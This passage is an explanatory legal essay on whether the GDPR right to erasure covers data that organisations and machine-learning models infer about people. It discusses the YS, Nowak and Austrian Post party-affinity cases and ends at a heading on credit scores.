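# Does the right to erasure reach what an AI model has inferred?

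## What the right to erasure covers and what a model can hold about a person

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, is a person's right to have an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. In European Union law it is Article 17 of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In the GDPR, the person is the "data subject", and the organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller". In each member state, a public regulator called a data protection authority enforces the rules and handles complaints.

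Data are fairly simple to delete when they are stored in a database row under someone's name. But organisations also hold a good deal of information that they have inferred about people, such as credit scores, guesses at their politics and predictions of illness. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from the records of many people, can also produce statements about a person that appear in no database. How much of this a person can have deleted depends on what counts as personal data and whether they have a legal ground for erasure.

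### The definition of personal data

Personal data, in the words of Article 4(1) of the GDPR, are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) is a detailed official commentary on those words. The Working Party was an advisory body of European data protection regulators, and its opinions did not bind courts. It was writing about the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the core of the definition word for word, so the analysis carries over.

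The Working Party read "any information" about as widely as the words allow. It includes facts, such as the presence of a substance in someone's blood, and opinions and assessments, such as "Titius is a reliable borrower" or "Titius is not expected to die soon". Information in any medium can qualify, including a tape recording or free text in an email. The information does not have to be true. The Working Party reasoned that the law already lets people challenge incorrect data about themselves, so it must cover incorrect data. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024), a legal study of how far data protection rights extend to inferences, makes the same point with the example of a man called John whom a controller's database lists as female. The entry is wrong, but it is still personal data about John. This breadth matters for inferences because they are assessments and are often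 mistaken.

The phrase "relating to" is harder to interpret. Information can relate to a person through any one of its content (it is about them), its purpose (someone uses it to evaluate or influence them) or its result (its use is likely to affect their rights or interests). The value of a house is information about an object when an analyst uses it to illustrate local property prices, but it becomes personal data about the owner when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. A taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite to send the nearest one to each customer is collecting data about cars, but the same data would show which drivers speed or rest, so the Working Party concluded that data protection rules should apply. The EU's Court of Justice has since considered how far this reasoning extends to written assessments, in cases about a residence-permit file and an exam script.

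The person must also be "identified or identifiable", which does not require a name. The Working Party gave the example of asylum seekers who hide their real names and live in a shelter under code numbers. Each number singles out one person, so any information staff attach to it is personal data. In another example, a journal printed a woman's X-ray with only her first name, which was so unusual that relatives and acquaintances who knew of her illness could identify her.

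Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, explains how to judge whether a person is identifiable. The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else to identify the person, taking into account cost, time, available technology and technological developments. The Working Party said of the equivalent test in the old directive that a merely hypothetical chance of singling someone out is not enough, and that the answer can change with time. While a controller that plans to keep data for only a month can consider what is possible today, keeping them for ten years means considering what may become possible in the ninth. A developer that keeps a model in service for years faces the same problem, since methods for extracting training data from models may improve in the meantime.

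Under Recital 26, the GDPR does not cover anonymous information, meaning information that relates to no identifiable person, including when it is used for statistics or research. The GDPR also does not cover data about dead people.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to this definition in Article 4(1), as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2026) linked the proposal to a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which a code replaces the name. The member states' governments announced their position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The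 EU institutions will negotiate next, and the 2016 wording stands until they produce a new law.

### When a person can demand erasure

A person cannot have data erased just by asking. Article 17(1) obliges the controller to erase only if one of six grounds applies, and four of these matter most here:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or processed them;
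- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for the processing;
- the person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (an objection to direct marketing succeeds without any such weighing);
- the controller processed the data unlawfully.

The remaining two cover data that some other law requires the controller to erase, and data that an online service collected from children.

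If a customer withdraws consent to an online shop's personalised recommendations, the shop must delete the browsing profile behind them unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. It does not have to delete invoices that tax law requires it to keep. Under Article 17(3), the right does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, public tasks, public health or legal claims. Another exception covers archiving, scientific or historical research and statistics, but only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's record from a dataset of millions would rarely do that, but a research group could plausibly argue that having to rebuild a large model after every request would.

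Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If people withdraw consent after a developer has trained a model on their data, the training therefore remains lawful, and the dispute is about what the developer still holds. Under Article 12, the controller must tell the person within one month what it has done about the request, or explain why it has refused and how to complain. It can extend that deadline by two months for complex or numerous requests.

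The GDPR does not define "erasure". In *Getting Data Subject Rights Right* (2019), a submission to the European Data Protection Board (the body that brings the EU's national regulators together), the academics Ausloos, Mahieu and Veale argued that anonymising a dataset does not satisfy an erasure request. On that view, a company cannot strip the name from a record and keep the rest. This recommendation has no legal force.

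### Provided, observed and inferred data

A controller can be given personal data, observe them or infer them. Someone who types a delivery address into a form provides data. A phone that logs its owner's location, or a website that logs clicks, collects observed data. Inferred data are new data that the controller derives from what it already has. Custers and Vrabec point out that the category depends on how the controller got the data, whatever they are about. A woman's age is provided data if she tells it to a company, but inferred data if the company calculates it from the date of birth she gave.

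Analysts can predict a person's sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity and substance abuse from their Facebook likes, with varying accuracy. Several of these fall under the GDPR's special categories of data, which Article 9 protects more strictly. Some inferences are things the person does not know, such as their life expectancy or risk of cancer in the next decade, and people are unlikely to ask for the deletion of an inference they have never heard of.

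Custers and Vrabec give two examples of how a general pattern can produce personal data once a controller links it to a person. The statistic "55% of all teenagers are gamers" is not personal data because it is about no one in particular. If a controller applies it to John, a teenager, and records a 55% probability that he is a gamer, that record is personal data about him. Similarly, the pattern that only adults have driving licences is not personal data. If the controller learns that John has a licence and concludes that he is an adult, that conclusion is personal data.

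Their table of which rights cover which data extends the right to erasure to inferred data but not to the categories and profiles in which controllers place people. That exclusion is open to doubt. They accept that a profile becomes personal data when a controller ascribes it to a person, and Article 17 covers "personal data concerning him or her" with no exception for labels. A marketing segment next to John's name looks much more like an inference about him than a general statistic.

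### How training turns records into weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input, and a large model can have billions of them. Before training, the developer collects the data, filters them and sometimes removes names and other identifiers. The weights start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a piece of data, such as a passage of text, has the model predict something about it, such as the next word, and measures the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form, the step is new weights = old weights − η × ∇L, where L is the error on that piece of data, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times, usually on batches of records. Each step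 starts from the weights the last one produced, so a record's contribution depends on all the earlier steps and affects all the later ones. As a result, the developer can't delete a record from the weights as it would delete a row from a database, or simply subtract the record's contribution after training.

Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Models in the dark*, a survey of how erasure and rectification work in machine learning, that what a model holds can differ from its training data in both directions. A model may fail to memorise a record because it has too few weights or because of chance in the order of training. It may also memorise a record and reproduce it word for word, and it can output things that were in no record, either by inferring them or by making them up. They therefore hold that anyone assessing what a model has stored has to examine the model itself, because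 the training data alone cannot show this. Hamburg's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Board have taken different positions on the separate question of whether the weights themselves are personal data.

### Three things a request might aim at

Suppose John asks a company to erase what it has concluded about him. The conclusion may be recorded in a database, as an entry with his name, the word "gamer" and a probability of 55%. The company can find and delete that entry, and it must do so if John has a ground for erasure, such as an objection to direct marketing. But if it keeps his date of birth and the general percentage for people his age, it can calculate the same figure again the next day. John's objection therefore matters as much as the deletion, because it bars the company from using the data for marketing again.

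He may instead be worried about a model output, a statement the model makes about him. Someone types his name into a chatbot and it replies that he spends his nights gaming. The model may have memorised a post of his, inferred the claim from other details in the question, or invented it. On the Working Party's reading, the origin makes no difference, since even a false statement about John is information relating to him. It is much less clear what the company should delete. The reply may be stored only in a log, and the model can produce it again as long as its weights stay the same. The strictest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without John's data, and Graßhoff and colleagues found disagreement about whether he can insist on it. Juliussen and colleagues, whom they quote, argue that Article 17 gives him a legal basis for demanding full retraining. CNIL, the French data protection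 authority, considers that a controller may in principle reject the request because retraining costs so much. Cost is not among the exceptions in Article 17(3), so CNIL's position has to rest on something else, such as the controller's freedom to conduct a business.

John may instead object to the generalisation itself, which the right to erasure reaches least. Recital 26 excludes information that doesn't relate to an identifiable person, such as "55% of all teenagers are gamers". Removing John's record also hardly changes the figure. If the company calculated it from 10,000 teenagers, 5,500 of them gamers, including John, then deleting his record leaves 5,499 out of 9,999, or 54.9955%. Rounded to a whole number, the company's estimate for John is still 55%, the same as for a teenager who was never in the dataset and has no record there to erase.

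## A residence-permit file and an exam script: when an assessment of someone is their data

When an official assesses a person, the file usually holds some facts, a conclusion and the reasoning that connects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has decided two cases about which parts of such a file are personal data. In 2014 it ruled largely against three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits, and in 2017 it ruled for an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam. Both cases arose under the 1995 directive, and in both the people assessed wanted to see an assessment, not to delete it. But access and erasure depend on the same definition of personal data, so if an assessment falls outside it, nobody can use data protection law to have the assessment erased.

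### The legal analysis in a residence-permit file

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), usually cited as *YS and Others*, concerned an internal document called the minute. A case officer in the Dutch immigration service wrote a minute to explain a draft decision to a reviser, or to justify the decision internally if the officer had authority to sign it. The minute gave the applicant's name, date of birth, nationality, gender, ethnicity, religion and language, then the case history and the applicant's statements. It ended with a "legal analysis", in which the officer assessed this information under the relevant law. The analysis could run from a few sentences to several pages, and the longer ones discussed whether the applicant's statements were credible.

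Until July 2009 the service gave the minute to any applicant who asked. It stopped because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officials had begun to record their exchanges of views less often. After that, applicants received only a summary of the personal data in it. YS, whose application the service had rejected, asked for the full minute, as did M and S, who had received permits but no reasons. Two Dutch courts asked the CJEU whether the legal analysis was personal data. The European Commission and the Greek, Austrian and Portuguese governments argued that it was, as long as it dealt with a particular person's situation. The Dutch, Czech and French governments argued that it was not.

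Before the judges decided, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, a member of the Court whose role is to advise them, gave an opinion that they were free to reject. Panopticon's *Legal analysis of individual’s situation is not their personal data* (2013), a post on an information-law blog, quotes her reasoning at length. In her view, only facts about a person can be personal data, and a legal analysis is not such a fact. Someone's address is personal data, for example, but an analysis of where they are domiciled for legal purposes is not. She accepted that an assessment may sometimes be personal data, such as when a person's weight is recorded as "obese" rather than in kilos, but the reasoning that leads to that word is not. She also saw no reason to think that applicants were specially qualified to check a legal analysis or ask for its erasure, since reviewing the decision was a task for an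 independent court.

The CJEU reached the same result but did not adopt her claim that only facts count. It held that the facts about the applicant are personal data, even when they appear in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself is not. The Court reasoned that the analysis is, at most, information about how the authority assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation.

The Court supported this by pointing to the purpose of the right of access. The right lets people check that their data are correct and that the controller is processing them lawfully, so that they can have errors rectified or data erased. An applicant can check whether the minute gives the right nationality, but the Court thought they could not check a legal analysis for accuracy and have it rectified in the same way. Seeing the analysis would therefore not protect the applicant's privacy. It would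 give them a right to see administrative documents, which the directive did not provide. A full and intelligible summary of the personal data was enough.

Korff (2014), a professor of international law, objected that the legal analyses clearly met the Working Party's test of content, purpose or result, because the authority had relied on them in evaluating the applicants and deciding how to treat them. Under that test, information can relate to someone without focusing on them, so an analysis mainly about the law could still relate to the applicant. The Court had not applied the test or explained why it should not.

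### The candidate's answers and the examiner's comments

Three years later, the CJEU did apply a test of this kind in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak had failed an open-book accounting and finance exam for the fourth time. After challenging the result without success, he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner considered that exam scripts are not generally personal data and declined to investigate, using a power meant for frivolous or vexatious complaints. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court referred the question to the CJEU.

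The Court held in paragraph 34 that "any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as objective information, provided that it relates to the person. Under paragraph 35, it does so when its content, purpose or effect links it to a particular person. Nowak's answers met the test in all three ways:

- Their content showed how much he knew and, in some cases, how he thought. A handwritten script also contained information about his handwriting.
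- The institute collected them for the purpose of evaluating his professional abilities and his suitability for the profession.
- Their use could affect his rights and interests, because passing or failing could determine whether he entered the profession.

The same reasoning covers the examiner's comments. They give the examiner's opinion of the candidate's performance, are meant to record that evaluation, and can affect the candidate's career. They are also information about the examiner. The Court saw no conflict, since the same information can be personal data about several people. This complicates erasure, because deleting a comment at the candidate's request also deletes data about the examiner. The judges did not say whose wishes should prevail, though they noted that national law may restrict people's rights to protect the rights of others.

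It made no difference whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could match the candidate number to a name. A scoring program that processes only customer numbers is in much the same position as the examiner, and its scores are personal data for a company that can match the numbers to its customers.

The CJEU also set two limits that matter for generalisations. In paragraph 41 it contrasted an exam, which is meant to establish how one person performed, with a representative survey, which is meant to obtain information independent of that person. The finding that 55% of teenagers are gamers is information of the second kind. In paragraph 58 the Court held that the exam questions are not, as such, the candidate's personal data.

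### Correcting and erasing an assessment

Nowak had asked only for access, but the Irish authorities had resisted partly because access would bring a right to rectification. The CJEU therefore explained what a candidate could correct. Candidates cannot use data protection law to replace wrong answers with right ones (paragraph 52), because the accuracy of data depends on its purpose (paragraph 53). Exam answers exist to show what the candidate knew at the time, and the mistakes are part of what they show.

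Paragraph 54 lists cases in which the data would be inaccurate. The institute might mix up two scripts and attribute one candidate's answers to another, or lose some of the cover sheets so that the answers are incomplete. The comments might also misrecord what the examiner thought. In that last case, the candidate can correct the record of the evaluation but not the evaluation itself. If the examiner marked a good answer harshly, a comment that records the harsh view is still accurate.

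Suppose that John has never played a video game and a company has calculated a 55% probability that he is a gamer. He can hardly call the figure inaccurate if the company records it as its own estimate, because 55% is what the calculation gave. But if the company simply records "gamer" as a fact about him, the entry is wrong, because its purpose is to state whether he plays. The table by Custers and Vrabec is stricter, since it extends the right to erasure to inferred data but not the right to rectification. On either view, someone who disagrees with an inference will often have a better chance of getting it erased than corrected.

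In paragraph 55, the Court said "it cannot be ruled out" that a candidate may have the right, after a certain period, to have the answers and comments erased, that is, destroyed. The directive allowed controllers to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purposes required. Once the exam procedure has closed and nobody can challenge the result, the script has no value as evidence, so the institute no longer needs to keep it in that form. Article 17 of the GDPR also lists data no longer being needed for their purposes as a ground for erasure.

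This is a cautious statement on a point the Court didn't have to decide, but it is the clearest support in either judgment for erasing an assessment. The candidate has to show only that the comments have served their purpose, not that they were unfair or mistaken. That is easier to show for an exam than for most commercial inferences, because an exam ends on a known date, whereas a company can say that it will need a marketing segment for as long as it is in business. A person placed in that segment would have to rely on another ground, such as an objection to direct marketing.

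### Whether the two judgments fit together

In paragraph 56 of *Nowak*, the CJEU distinguished *YS* rather than overruling it. It reasoned that giving a candidate access to their answers and the comments on them serves the purpose of protecting privacy, because the candidate can check whether they are accurate and whether the institute still needs them. In *YS* it had held that applicants could not check a legal analysis in this way.

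The examples of inaccuracy in paragraph 54 of *Nowak* would apply just as well to a residence-permit file. The immigration service could put one applicant's analysis in another applicant's file, or a minute could misstate the case officer's view of the applicant's credibility. In *YS* the Court used the purpose of the access right to support a narrow definition of personal data, but in *Nowak* it held that the rights that follow from classifying information as personal data cannot affect the classification. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, exam scripts would also lose every other protection, including the rules on lawful processing and supervision by a regulator.

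One way to reconcile the cases is to treat the inputs and the conclusion as personal data and the reasoning that links them as something else. Sharpston's example of a person's weight shows how this would work. Suppose a clinic's software records that John weighs 95 kg and is 1.75 m tall. It divides his weight by the square of his height to get a body mass index of 31.0, and labels him obese because the index is 30 or more. His weight, his height, the index and the label are all information about him. The formula and the threshold are the same for every patient, and he could not have them erased.

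The Court's treatment of exam questions fits this reading well. Examiners use the questions to evaluate the candidate, and the questions affect the result, yet they are not the candidate's data. It seems to follow that a tool does not become a person's data just because someone uses it to judge that person. The GDPR also deals with the logic of automated decisions separately. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about that logic in certain cases, but Article 17 gives no matching right to have it deleted.

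The reading works less well for reasoning about a particular person, such as a case officer's explanation of why one applicant's story is not believable. In *YS* the Court excluded such reasoning from the definition of personal data, along with the rest of the legal analysis. But under *Nowak*, an examiner's comment that a candidate has misunderstood how to allocate overheads is personal data, even though it is also a step towards a mark. After *Nowak*, the better view is probably that a statement evaluating a person is their data even when it forms part of an argument, and that *YS* now excludes little more than the interpretation and application of the law. A controller can still cite *YS* to argue that its reasoning is not personal data.

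Neither case concerned automated inference, which limits what either can settle about AI. In both, a person wrote the assessment, and the person assessed knew it existed. Some of Sharpston's arguments depend on such facts. As Panopticon reports, she also argued that writing a legal analysis is not "processing" under the directive, because a person controls it from start to finish. That argument would fail for a score calculated by software. Her point that a court can review the decision also does not apply to someone a retailer has put in a marketing segment. Partly because of this gap, the Oxford academics Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a separate right to reasonable inferences.

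The comparison with exam questions is also weaker for a trained model. Examiners can write the questions without using any candidate's data, and the formula for body mass index contains nothing about John. A model's weights are derived from people's records, and the model may have memorised some of them. Even if a court accepted that the reasoning behind a conclusion is not personal data, it might still have to decide whether the weights contain personal data from those records.

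### What later judgments have done with the test

Later rulings have kept the broad definition from *Nowak*. Cédric Burton, a data protection lawyer, surveys them in *Rethinking Personal Data*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. He writes that the Court reaffirmed the content, purpose or effect test in *IAB Europe*, a case about a string of characters that encodes a website visitor's privacy choices. In *OC v Commission*, he adds, the Court again stressed that the definition covers subjective as well as objective information.

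The CJEU's September 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, directly concerned opinions. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Some commenters complained that the board had not told them it would do this, and the data protection regulator for the EU institutions agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the regulator's decision, partly because the regulator had not examined the content, purpose or effect of the comments.

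On appeal, the Court of Justice held that this was a mistake. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Clarifies Concepts of Personal and Pseudonomysed Data* (2025), a note by a Brussels law firm, explains that the regulator had examined the content and did not also have to assess purpose and effect, because the three criteria are alternatives. The Court added that a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and so necessarily relates to the author. Burton reads this as adding to the test without replacing it.

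The addition does little to help a person assessed by someone else. It makes an opinion the data of the person whose opinion it is, so John would still need the test from *Nowak* to show that an opinion about him is his data. That should be easy when a company has recorded the opinion under his name. It may be harder when the company passes its inferences to a partner under a code instead of his name, because the Court also held that coded data may be personal for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Burton points out that such a recipient would have no duty to respond to an erasure request. The case went back to the General Court, but both sides then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*, so the General Court never applied the ruling to the comments.

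The CJEU judgment closest to commercial inference is *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde and CRIF* (2023), which concerned a person's access to the data that an Austrian credit agency held. The Court described personal data as including information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. Sharpston had accepted only that assessments may sometimes be personal data. After *CRIF*, a company that has recorded such an assessment of a named person will find it hard to argue that the assessment is not personal data, whether an employee or a program made it.

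## Austrian Post's guesses about party loyalty

Österreichische Post, Austria's postal company, also sold addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it estimated how receptive people across the country were to advertising from each of the main political parties, and stored these "party affinities" under their names. A man sued over his own entry, and Austria's Supreme Court ruled on part of his claim in OGH (2021). The data protection authority ordered the company to stop, and the Supreme Administrative Court reviewed that order in VwGH (2021). Both citations use the courts' German initials.

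### How the company made its estimates

Polling institutes ran anonymous surveys for Austrian Post, asking people about their age, education, income and place of residence, and whether they were interested in election advertising from the parties. The company used such characteristics to define marketing groups, most with more than a hundred members. For each group, an algorithm combined the survey answers with regional election results to calculate how likely a member was to be interested in a given party's advertising. The company then sorted named people into the groups by address, age, sex and similar details, some of them bought from other address dealers, and gave each person the likelihoods calculated for their group.

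Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 200 surveyed men in their fifties in one district, or 30%, wanted advertising from a certain party. If the company rated 30% as "high", it would record "high" for every man of that age in the district, whether or not he had answered the survey.

The database held each person's title, name, address and date of birth. It could also hold one of four values (very low, low, high or very high) for each of five parties. The company sold such data to two political parties and an organisation close to a party.

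The press reported the practice on 7 January 2019, and two days later the company's board decided to give up trading in party affinities. In February a lawyer wrote to ask what data it held about him. The reply, which he received in May, included these ratings of him as a possible target for election advertising:

- the conservative ÖVP: very low
- the liberal Neos: very low
- the Greens: low
- the far-right FPÖ: high

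The company had not sold his data, because he was on an opt-out list for advertising mail. But he had never consented to the processing, and he found the last rating insulting and shameful, since he had no sympathy for parties on the right-wing fringe. He asked the courts to stop the company from processing data that revealed his political opinions, order it to erase that data, and award him €1,000 in damages. By 4 June 2019 the company had deleted the party affinities, including his, so the later stages of the case were about the ban on processing and the damages.

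### Whether a statistical guess is personal data

The company argued that its figures described anonymous groups. On this view, the "high" rating was an average for a type of person, and attaching it to someone's name did not make it information about that person. Knyrim, a legal commentator, had taken a similar position in a 2019 article, and the courts considered and rejected his argument.

The OGH asked whether a statement describes a group or marks an individual as a member of one. A large company's announcement that sick leave among its staff has risen by a certain percentage gives no information about any particular employee. But an advertiser that assigns the residents of a street to a class of purchasing power because of who lives there marks each resident as belonging to that class. The party affinities also marked individuals. It did not matter that Austrian Post had calculated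 them from other people's anonymous answers, or that they might be wrong.

The Federal Administrative Court heard the company's challenge to the authority's order before the VwGH did. It applied the test of content, purpose or effect from the Irish exam case and found that the affinities met all three parts. Their content was an assessment of how a particular person was likely to respond to a party's advertising. Their purpose was to avoid wasting advertising on uninterested people. Their effect was that the rating could determine whether a person received a party's advertising.

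The company objected that the same reasoning would make it illegal to publish election results, since anyone who knows where a person lives can use local results to guess how they voted. The VwGH replied that an election analysis does not assign its figures to individuals. A reader could use one to guess a neighbour's politics, but Austrian Post had already made the guess and recorded it under the person's name.

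The company also relied on the CJEU's ruling on residence-permit files. The VwGH saw no parallel between a legal analysis and a calculated estimate of a particular person's political leanings. Its reasoning supports a narrow reading of the residence-permit case, at least for commercial inferences. Both Austrian courts considered the point so clear that they declined to refer it to the CJEU.

### Whether the guess reveals a political opinion

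Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The company argued that data could reveal an opinion only if they came from something the person had done or said. The company knew of nothing political that the lawyer had done. It had inferred his supposed interest in the FPÖ from details such as his age, sex and address.

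The OGH relied on the purpose of Article 9, which is to protect people from discrimination. An employer who rejects an applicant as a supposed FPÖ sympathiser harms the applicant even if the guess is wrong. The court therefore held that the prohibition covers presumed political preferences as well as actual ones. It added that the lawyer's four ratings, read together, plainly attributed a political opinion to him.

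Before the VwGH, the company argued instead that if only combinations of high and low values revealed an opinion, whether an entry was sensitive would vary from person to person. The VwGH answered that rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude, so the whole category of data was sensitive whatever a particular entry contained. An indirect indication is enough if an average, objective outsider could recognise the opinion from it.

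The OGH accepted, however, that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. A home address may correlate with voting, but an ordinary address list is not a list of political opinions. The court left open whether the prohibition also covers using an address to estimate someone's politics, because the lawyer had complained only about the resulting estimate.

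In August 2022 the CJEU ruled on a related question in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. OT, the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania, had not filed a declaration of private interests, which would have included details about his spouse or partner. The country's ethics commission published parts of such declarations online. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The CJEU held that publishing data from which a sensitive fact can be deduced in this way counts as processing special categories of data.

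Austrian Post recorded its deduction, whereas the Lithuanian commission would have published only a fact from which others could make one. If that fact is sensitive, a recorded deduction must be too. The CJEU later added, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, which supports the Austrian courts on false guesses. *OT* leaves more doubt about weaker deductions, since a spouse's name usually reveals sexual orientation, while an address makes a party preference only slightly more likely.

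Classifying the guesses as sensitive data matters for erasure because processing such data generally requires explicit consent, which Austrian Post did not have. The company pointed to a provision of Austrian trade law on marketing classifications, but the OGH noted that the same law requires express consent for sensitive data. The processing was therefore unlawful, and unlawful processing is one of the six grounds for erasure in Article 17. A person in the lawyer's position does not have to prove the guess wrong or wait until the company no longer needs it. With a less sensitive inference, such as the guess that John is a gamer, a company could argue that it had a legitimate interest in making it, and John might have to object before he could have it erased.

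### Deletion, the ban and the money

The data protection authority opened its investigation on 8 January 2019, the day after the press reports. On 11 February it ordered the company to stop processing party affinities immediately and to delete the existing ones within two weeks, unless an exception in Article 17(3) applied. The company deleted them, except data it needed for threatened lawsuits. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the deletion order in November 2020 because the order no longer served a purpose. In another person's case, published by the legal database JUSLINE, the same court found that the company had deleted all the affinities and other marketing classifications in that person's record.

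The exception for lawsuits may, awkwardly, give a company good reason to keep the entries of the people most likely to sue over them, though the company may then use those entries only for the litigation.

The VwGH upheld the ban on future processing. The company argued that the ban made no sense once the data were gone, but the court reasoned that deletion removes the results of past unlawful processing, while a ban prevents more of it. The OGH took the same approach to the lawyer's claim. Austrian Post said there was no danger of repetition because it could not restore the destroyed data. The court noted that the company still had its licence to trade in addresses and still insisted that it had acted lawfully. Nothing prevented it from processing new data about the lawyer's supposed politics, so he was entitled to an injunction.

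The OGH based this injunction on Article 79 of the GDPR, which guarantees an effective remedy in court. That basis has looked weaker since *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), in which the CJEU held that the GDPR does not itself give people a preventive injunction against future unlawful processing when they are not asking for erasure. Member states may still provide one in national law. Someone who wants to stop a company from repeating an inference may therefore depend on national law, a regulator's ban or the right to object.

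The lower courts had refused the lawyer damages because his annoyance was not serious enough. The OGH referred that question to the CJEU, which answered it in *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) in May 2023. It held that a person seeking compensation must show that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, and that the breach alone is not enough. But national courts may not require non-material damage, such as distress, to reach a certain level of seriousness, which helps people who are upset by what a company has inferred about them. National rules determine the amount, as long as they compensate the damage in full.

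The authority had also fined the company €18 million. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the fine in November 2020 because the authority had not attributed the infringement to a particular person in the company. The authority appealed to the VwGH, which could rely on the CJEU's ruling in a German case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), that no such attribution is necessary. The Federal Administrative Court later confirmed a heavy fine, according to 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025).

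In June 2026 the case came back to the Supreme Administrative Court, which found that the company had been grossly negligent (VwGH, 2026). Its data protection staff had reviewed the affinities and wrongly concluded that they were not personal data, so the staff never asked whether the affinities were sensitive. The court counted the review in the company's favour when considering the fine, but held that deterrence was still relevant despite the earlier ban. Holzhofer (2026) gives the fine as €13 million in *13 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Ö Aktiengesellschaft*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines.

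### Whether erasure reaches a profile

Because Austrian Post deleted the affinities before the higher courts ruled, neither the OGH nor the VwGH had to decide exactly how far Article 17 reaches. The two most direct statements on this question, one from regulators and one from academics, appear to disagree.

In the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often cited as WP251, the EU's regulators in the Article 29 Working Party took the view that the right to erasure applies to both the input data used to create a profile and the output, meaning the profile itself or the score assigned to the person. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the final version in 2018. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to handle a complaint. By contrast, the table by Custers and Vrabec excludes categories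 and profiles from the right.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "profile". The Article 29 Working Party describes profiling in three stages: collecting data, analysing them automatically to find correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. Its example is a data broker that compiles information about people, places them in segments and sells the result. The profile a person can have erased is the product of the third stage, such as a segment or score attached to them.

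Custers and Vrabec also use the word for group profiles, which the second stage produces. One of their examples is that people who buy beer are also likely to buy nappies. If the "no" in their table refers to patterns like this, it does not conflict with the Working Party's view, because the Working Party did not claim that anyone could have such a pattern erased.

But this can't fully explain the table, because its title refers to categories of personal data, and a group profile that identifies nobody would not belong in it. The abstract describes the column more narrowly, as the categories or profiles "in which data subjects are placed by data controllers". On that reading, the table conflicts with the guidelines, because a person could not have their own placement in a segment deleted.

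The lawyer's entry shows how hard it would be to apply the distinction between inferences and categories. The company labelled the field "possible target group for election advertising", followed by the party's name, and gave it the value "high". The label describes a category the company placed him in, but the company inferred the value statistically. Under the table, he can have the entry erased if it counts as an inference but not if it counts as a category.

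The table is also hard to reconcile with its own row on the right to object, which Custers and Vrabec extend to categories and profiles. If John can object to being placed in the "gamer" segment for direct marketing, his objection gives him a ground for erasure, so it is hard to see why he could not have the entry deleted. The Working Party's reading fits the text better, and the Austrian authority's deletion order is consistent with it.

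The same guidelines cover the input data, but each item needs its own ground for erasure. Austrian Post had no lawful basis for storing a guess about the lawyer's politics, though it could keep using his address to deliver his letters.

### The formula behind the guesses

The deletion removed the ratings attached to people. Neither court required the company to delete the survey results, the marketing groups or the probabilities calculated for those groups. The VwGH stated that the survey data and statistical values were not at issue, and the OGH said the same of the lawyer's claim, which concerned the estimate about him.

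He would have found it hard to go further. The surveys were anonymous, and the company could calculate the probabilities even if he had taken part in none of them. A figure for men of a certain age in a certain district contained nothing he could identify as his own, even though the company used it to produce a statement about him. The regulators' guidelines treat the search for correlations as a stage of profiling, but the right to erasure covers only personal data.

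As with John's 55%, anyone with the group figures and the lawyer's address, age and sex could recalculate the same "high" after the deletion. The injunction barred the company from doing that to him, and the authority barred it from doing so to anyone for address trading or direct marketing without their consent.

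## Credit scores and the proposed right to reasonable inferences

Austrian Post's estimates affected which election advertising people received, but a credit agency's estimates can lead to someone being refused a loan or a phone contract. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Since 2023 the CJEU has given three judgments on credit agencies that bear on what a person can do about an inference.

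### When a score is itself a decision

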